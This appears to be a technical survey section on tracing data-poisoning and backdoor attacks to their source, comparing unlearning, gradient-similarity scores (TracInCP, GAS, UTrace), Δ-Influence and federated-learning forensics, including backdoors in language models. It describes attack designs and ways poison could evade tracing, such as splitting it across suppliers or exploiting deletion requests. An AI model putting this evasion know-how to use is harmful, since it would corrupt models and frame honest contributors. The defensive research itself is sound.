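An investigator can check whether a deletion played a part by running the attack event through a version of the model saved before the deletion. If the older model gives the right answer and the newer one does not, the deletion request and the name of whoever made it become evidence. Unlearning can also damage a model in general, so the investigator needs a comparison. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* uses one that would suit an investigation, unlearning randomly chosen clean examples as well. This lowered the model's ordinary accuracy by a similar amount, so the loss was not specific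 to the examples that had kept the backdoor dormant.

Arazzi and colleagues believe that no defence can fully stop an attack in which the deleted data are clean, because a filter on deletion requests would find nothing suspicious.

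## Tracing by gradient similarity, and how it compares

An investigator can also trace an attack by gradient similarity, which doesn't change the model. This method uses a record of the original training to find the examples that repeatedly pushed the model towards the attacker's answer. Because it involves no unlearning, attacks that exploit the no-knowledge label don't directly affect it.

### Comparing gradients across the training run

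1. During training, the company saves a copy of the model's parameters at regular intervals. Each copy is a checkpoint.
2. After an attack event, the investigator loads each checkpoint and computes the gradient of the loss on the attack event, measured against the attacker's answer.
3. At the same checkpoint, the investigator computes the gradient of the ordinary loss on every training example.
4. For each example, the investigator takes the inner product of the two gradients, multiplies it by the learning rate at that checkpoint and adds up the results over all checkpoints.

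Pruthi, Liu and colleagues introduced this score, called TracInCP, in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. Leaving out a constant, it is

TracInCP(*i*) = ∑ₜ ηₜ × (*g*ᵢ,ₜ · *g*ₐ,ₜ),

where *t* runs over the checkpoints, ηₜ is the learning rate, *g*ᵢ,ₜ is the gradient of training example *i* and *g*ₐ,ₜ is the gradient of the attack event. Each term estimates how far one update on the example would lower the loss on the attack event, by the same first-order approximation that gave the effect of a first unlearning step.

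An earlier version, TracIn, scored an example using only the updates that included it, so two identical pictures could get very different scores. In an experiment by Hammoudeh and Lowd, the median loss on the poison varied by seven orders of magnitude within one epoch, and a picture used early in that epoch would have scored far higher than an identical one used later. TracInCP removes this effect by scoring every example at every checkpoint.

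### Why direction works better than size

TracInCP still underrates poison that the model has learned well, because its low loss makes the gradients small, and the inner products with them.

Hammoudeh and Lowd demonstrated the problem in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*. They trained networks to tell frogs from aeroplanes using 10,000 pictures, and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane" to the training data. These networks always classified new zeros as "airplane", while networks trained without the added zeros classified them almost at random, so the added zeros had clearly caused the behaviour. Yet none of four standard influence methods, including TracInCP, consistently ranked the added zeros among the five most influential examples.

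Their solution, called GAS (gradient aggregated similarity), divides each inner product by the lengths of the two gradients:

GAS(*i*) = ∑ₜ ηₜ × (*g*ᵢ,ₜ · *g*ₐ,ₜ) / (‖*g*ᵢ,ₜ‖ × ‖*g*ₐ,ₜ‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In the following invented example, the model has two parameters, the company saved two checkpoints and the learning rate is 0.1 at both.

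| | Gradient at checkpoint 1 | Gradient at checkpoint 2 | TracInCP | GAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack event | (3, 4) | (0.3, 0.4) | – | – |
| Poisoned picture | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.03, 0.04) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Clean but difficult picture | (4, 0) | (0, 2) | 1.28 | 0.14 |

The poisoned picture's gradient points in exactly the same direction as the attack event's at both checkpoints, but its magnitude is small. TracInCP therefore ranks the clean picture first, while GAS ranks the poisoned one first. Unlike a TracInCP score, a GAS score doesn't estimate a change in the loss and is useful only for comparing examples.

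In tests published in 2022, GAS found nearly all the poison in a speech-recognition backdoor and in a text attack with 50 poisoned examples among more than 67,000. It found most of the poison in two image attacks. Hammoudeh and Lowd also report that it still worked against an attacker who optimised the poison to evade it.

The scores can help an investigator decide whether an error came from an attack. Most training examples have only a weak influence on an ordinary input, whereas an input targeted by an attack has a group of training examples with unusually high scores. Hammoudeh and Lowd remove that group, retrain and repeat until the wrong answer disappears. This supplements the gradient scores with a direct test of whether the wrong answer depends on the removed examples, but it requires one or more training runs. It doesn't prove that every removed example was poisoned, because removing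 enough clean data could also change the answer.

### From examples to contributors

Rose and colleagues extended GAS to contributors in UTrace. Averaging the scores of all of a contributor's examples would hide a small amount of poison, so UTrace averages only the *k* highest:

score of contributor = (sum of the *k* highest GAS scores in its data) / *k*.

Suppose a guilty supplier's five pictures score 0.19, 0.18, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and an honest supplier's score 0.12, 0.11, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08. The honest supplier has the higher overall average, 0.100 against 0.086. With *k* = 2, only each supplier's two highest scores are averaged, which gives the guilty supplier 0.185 and the honest one 0.115.

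Duplicates don't lower GAS scores, because GAS uses only the gradients of the example and the attack event at saved parameters, not the number of copies in the training set. If suppliers three and seven delivered the same yellow squares, their copies get the same scores. The copies do affect the parameters saved at each checkpoint, but no supplier's score depends on whether another supplier's copies would keep the backdoor working.

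An attacker could still dilute the score by giving each supplier fewer than *k* poisoned pictures. Rose and colleagues used *k* = 32 on CIFAR-10, so an attacker splitting 500 poisoned pictures equally would need at least 16 suppliers to get below that.

### UTrace and unlearning on the same attacks

The table compares the two methods with ten contributors. In each cell, the first figure is for unlearning and the second for UTrace.

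| Data and attack | Average precision, one guilty | Average precision, four guilty | Share of the four guilty accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 100% / 95% |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 0.91 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.91 | 0% / 0% |
| CIFAR-10, subpopulation | 1.00 / 0.98 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 2% / 24% |
| CIFAR-10, Sleeper Agent | 0.996 / 0.889 | 0.981 / 0.898 | 9% / 0.2% |
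| CIFAR-10, noisy BadNets | 0.65 / 1.00 | 0.54 / 1.00 | 0% / 95% |
| CIFAR-10, class-dependent BadNets | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 1.00 | 19% / 78% |
| CIFAR-10, noisy and class-dependent | 0.32 / 1.00 | 0.53 / 1.00 | 0.2% / 90% |
| Fashion-MNIST, BadNets | 1.00 / 0.94 | 1.00 / 0.95 | 99.7% / 75% |
| Fashion-MNIST, subpopulation | 1.00 / 0.88 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.7% / 27% |
| SST-2, BadNets | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.98 | 0% / 34% |
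| SST-2, style | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 5% / 85% |
| EMBER, BadNets | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.78 / 0.92 | 0% / 2% |
| EMBER, explanation-guided | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 6% / 98% |

Rose and colleagues report results for 19 combinations of attack and dataset. With one guilty contributor, UTrace ranks contributors better in eight, unlearning does in six, and the two tie in five. But six of UTrace's eight wins are against the noisy and class-dependent backdoors, which the researchers designed to defeat unlearning. In the other 13 combinations, unlearning does better in six and UTrace in two.

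With four guilty contributors, UTrace does better than unlearning on five of the same 13 combinations and worse on three. Its advantage is larger when the company applies a threshold. UTrace then catches a higher share of the guilty contributors in nine combinations, and unlearning does so in three.

UTrace also makes it easier to set one threshold for different attacks, because cosines have a fixed range, whereas the losses from unlearning differ enormously in scale. In the tests with ten contributors, the threshold meant to flag 0.1% of honest contributors never flagged more than 0.16% of them with UTrace, but flagged up to 2.47% with unlearning. At that threshold, UTrace still misses many attackers, including almost all of those in the Sleeper Agent tests with four guilty contributors.

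The noisy backdoor probably fails against UTrace because UTrace uses only the *k* best examples. Even if only a tenth of the 2,500 poisoned pictures carry the label from the attack event, that leaves 250, and UTrace needs 32. Noise may even help UTrace. On Fashion-MNIST, it ranked the noisy backdoor's contributor first every time but scored only 0.94 on plain BadNets. This may be because a model learns a plain backdoor so completely that its gradients almost vanish at later checkpoints, and the cosine gives a tiny gradient's direction as much weight as a large one's. Rose and colleagues did not test this explanation.

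UTrace was clearly worse than unlearning against Sleeper Agent, a result that is harder to explain. Like Witches' Brew, Sleeper Agent perturbs pictures so that their gradients match the one the attacker needs, which should make both attacks easy to find by gradient similarity. UTrace did put a guilty contributor first in every Witches' Brew case.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Rose and colleagues built UTrace, ran both methods and chose the settings for each. They report how different values of *k* affect UTrace, but only one configuration of unlearning per dataset. They designed attacks against unlearning but none against UTrace. However, the team included Lycklama, who led the work on Camel, so they knew unlearning well.

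The choice of *k* matters a lot. With four guilty contributors, raising it from 32 to 64 reduced the share of BadNets contributors caught from nearly 100% to under 40%. For the subpopulation attack, *k* = 256 worked best. Rose and colleagues explain that clean examples dominate the average if *k* is too large. This explanation fits the subpopulation attack, in which each of the four contributors holds about 250 poisoned pictures. It fits BadNets less well, because each contributor there holds about 625, more than enough to fill all 64 places. Either many clean pictures score higher than the poison, or something other than dilution causes the drop. An investigator who doesn't know the type of attack can't adjust *k* to it.

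UTrace also depends on which checkpoints the company saves. Nobody knows during training what the attack event will be, so Rose and colleagues space the checkpoints evenly. They warn that this may work badly if the model learns the attack very early or very late.

UTrace saves computation by using gradients from only the last one or two layers. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that a network's first and last layers can account for more than half of the magnitude of an attack event's gradient, and that which of the two dominates depends on the attack. An attack that mainly affects early layers might therefore leave a weaker trace in the layers UTrace uses. Rose and colleagues suggest that poison could evade UTrace in a similar way, by changing the network's features without pointing directly at the attacker's goal, but they did not build such an attack.

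### Cheaper preparation, slower queries

UTrace computes the training examples' gradients in advance and compresses them with random projections, which replace each long list of numbers with a short one while preserving inner products on average. For CIFAR-10, it keeps 64 numbers per picture at each of 50 checkpoints, or 160 million numbers in total, which take up 0.64 gigabytes at four bytes each before secret sharing. Contributors can delete their data afterwards.

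| CIFAR-10 under secure computation | Unlearning (Camel) | UTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation, semi-honest protocol | 696 hours | 374 hours |
| Preparation, malicious protocol | 2,734 hours | 1,372 hours |
| One query, malicious protocol, local network | 27 seconds | 187 to 217 seconds |
| One query, malicious protocol, long-distance connection | 73 minutes | 370 to 374 minutes |

A UTrace query takes five to eight times as long as an unlearning query because the servers run the attack event through 50 checkpoints instead of ten altered models. Rose and colleagues nevertheless describe the extra time as slight. On a local network, the company would have to make more than 25,000 queries before the extra time used up the 1,362 hours saved in preparation. Only unlearning needs more preparation as the number of contributors grows. With ten contributors, each method makes 50 passes over the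 CIFAR-10 data, and UTrace's passes are faster because they compute gradients for only the last layer. With twenty, unlearning would need 100 passes, while UTrace would still need 50.

To speed up queries, UTrace can first choose 512 candidates per contributor by their inner products and compute cosines only for those. This shortcut failed to select the relevant poison in the film reviews, so Rose and colleagues scored every review. It probably failed because the inner product penalises examples with low loss, the weakness that GAS removes.

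### Altering the attack event

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, start from influence functions, which estimate the effect of single training examples. (This is not the group behind Anti-Backdoor Learning.) Apart from its sign, an influence function has the form

*g*ₐᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*ᵢ,

where *H* is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters. The method needs only the finished model and the training data, with no checkpoints. Used directly, influence functions flag too many clean examples, so Δ-Influence measures how the scores change when the investigator alters the attack event:

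1. Compute every training example's influence on the attack event.
2. Give the attack event a random label and blur, rotate or recolour the picture.
3. Compute the influences again and subtract the old ones.
4. Repeat with other labels and alterations.
5. Flag an example if its influence drops sharply in all but a few of these trials.

The poisoned examples train the model to give one wrong answer on one kind of input, so changing both the answer and the input should remove their influence. The influence of clean examples changes less consistently.

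Li and colleagues poisoned 500 pictures in CIFAR-10. In CIFAR-100 they poisoned 125, or 350 for BadNets. The table gives precision, then recall. The frequency trigger is an almost invisible pattern that covers the whole picture.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 17.6% / 99.1% | 37.3% / 96.9% |
| Frequency trigger | 13.3% / 100% | 2.9% / 100% |
| Witches' Brew | 3.3% / 19.4% | 2.1% / 62.4% |

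When models were retrained without the pictures Δ-Influence flagged, every attack succeeded less than 5% of the time. The next-best methods achieved this in three of the six cases. Δ-Influence therefore works well for repairing a model, but it provides much weaker evidence against a supplier, because on CIFAR-10 it also flagged about 2,300 clean pictures for BadNets and 2,800 for Witches' Brew.

For Witches' Brew, removing the flagged set, which contained about 97 of the 500 poisoned pictures, stopped the attack completely, while removing the other 403 left its success rate at 100%. Li and colleagues conclude that only a few of the poisoned pictures are responsible for the attack's success. But the flagged set also included 2,800 clean pictures, and losing them could by itself have changed the answer on the attacked input. Removing only the 97 poisoned pictures would distinguish between the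 two explanations.

More attack events improve the precision. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, it rose from 49% with one BadNets event to 67% with five, but ten events brought almost no further gain. Li and colleagues set the thresholds with a small validation set, presumably one in which they knew which examples were poisoned. An investigator facing an unknown attack would not have such a set.

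### Malicious clients in federated learning

In federated learning, a malicious client can poison its data or manipulate the update it sends to the server, for example by scaling it up to outweigh other clients' updates. FLForensics (Jia et al., NeurIPS 2025) traces both kinds of attack.

The server saves the shared model and the clients' updates in some of the training rounds. It then gives each client the score

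*s*ᵢ = −∑ₜ αₜ × (*g*ₐ,ₜ · *u*ᵢ,ₜ),

where *u*ᵢ,ₜ is the client's update and αₜ is the server's learning rate. This is TracInCP with a client's whole update in place of one example's gradient. The minus sign is there because an update already points in the direction that lowers the client's loss. There is no normalisation, so a client that multiplies its update also multiplies its score.

Honest clients with many examples of the attacker's target class also get high scores. To separate them from attackers, the server computes a second score, *s*′ᵢ, using a second input with the target label but no trigger, as in the test on unbalanced pictures. This score should be high for these honest clients and low for attackers.

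A clustering algorithm then groups clients with similar pairs of scores. The server keeps the groups whose average *s* is positive, and flags as malicious any of these groups whose ratio of *s*′ to *s* is no higher than the ratio for all the kept groups combined. Suppose two attackers each have *s* = 10 and *s*′ = 1, and three honest specialists each have *s* = 6 and *s*′ = 9. The combined ratio is 29/38, or about 0.76. The attackers' ratio is 0.1 and the specialists' is 1.5, so the server flags only the attackers.

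The combined ratio is a weighted average of the groups' ratios, so at least one group always has a ratio at or below it. If any group has a positive average score, the rule will flag someone as an attacker, even if the error was an ordinary mistake. The server must therefore first establish that an attack occurred, and Jia and colleagues describe how to adapt their method to do this.

Jia and colleagues prove, under their definition of a poisoning attack, that *s*′ − *s* is smaller for malicious clients than for honest ones, and they report accurate tracing on five datasets. They assume an honest server that can see each client's update. This assumption doesn't hold in UTrace's secure setting, where no single server can read what a contributor supplied.

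### Poison in language models

The text results for both UTrace and GAS come from RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, trained to classify film reviews. In a generative language model, the attack event is a prompt and its entire response, and there is no short list of classes.

Apparently no one has published a test of tracing poison in a generative language model by unlearning parts of its training data. The closest work is an experiment on GPT-2 in which Pawelczyk and colleagues tried to remove poison they had already identified. A tracing test would first need a suitable no-knowledge label. Training the model to give equal probability to every word fragment in a vocabulary of 100,000 would teach it to write gibberish, which might damage it far more than the same kind of label damages a ten-class classifier.

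*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested gradient-based tracing on three language models fine-tuned with 5,000 instructions, 5% of them poisoned. The poisoned instructions began with the trigger "TY", and their responses expressed a different sentiment. Given a prompt that activated the backdoor, gradient-based methods consistently did poorly at finding the poisoned examples, which the paper attributes to their close similarity to clean ones. The paper's own method, RepT, which traces gradients through the model's internal representations, ranked almost all the poisoned examples above the clean ones.

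The result can also depend on what the investigator measures. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) reports backdoor tests on models with eight to nine billion parameters, scored with a metric close to average precision. In one test, a random ranking scored 0.105, while gradient similarity scored 0.095 using the loss on the whole response and 0.296 using the margin by which the model preferred its answer. A response contains many words that the backdoor does not affect, and these may obscure the few that it does. An unlearning score computed from the loss on a whole response could have the same problem.

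When methods disagree this much, a company could choose the one whose results implicate the supplier it already wants to blame. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026), which compares several approaches on language models, warns of this kind of selection and notes that a single approach may give an incomplete picture. A supplier would be better protected if the contract specified the tracing method and its settings before anyone saw a score.
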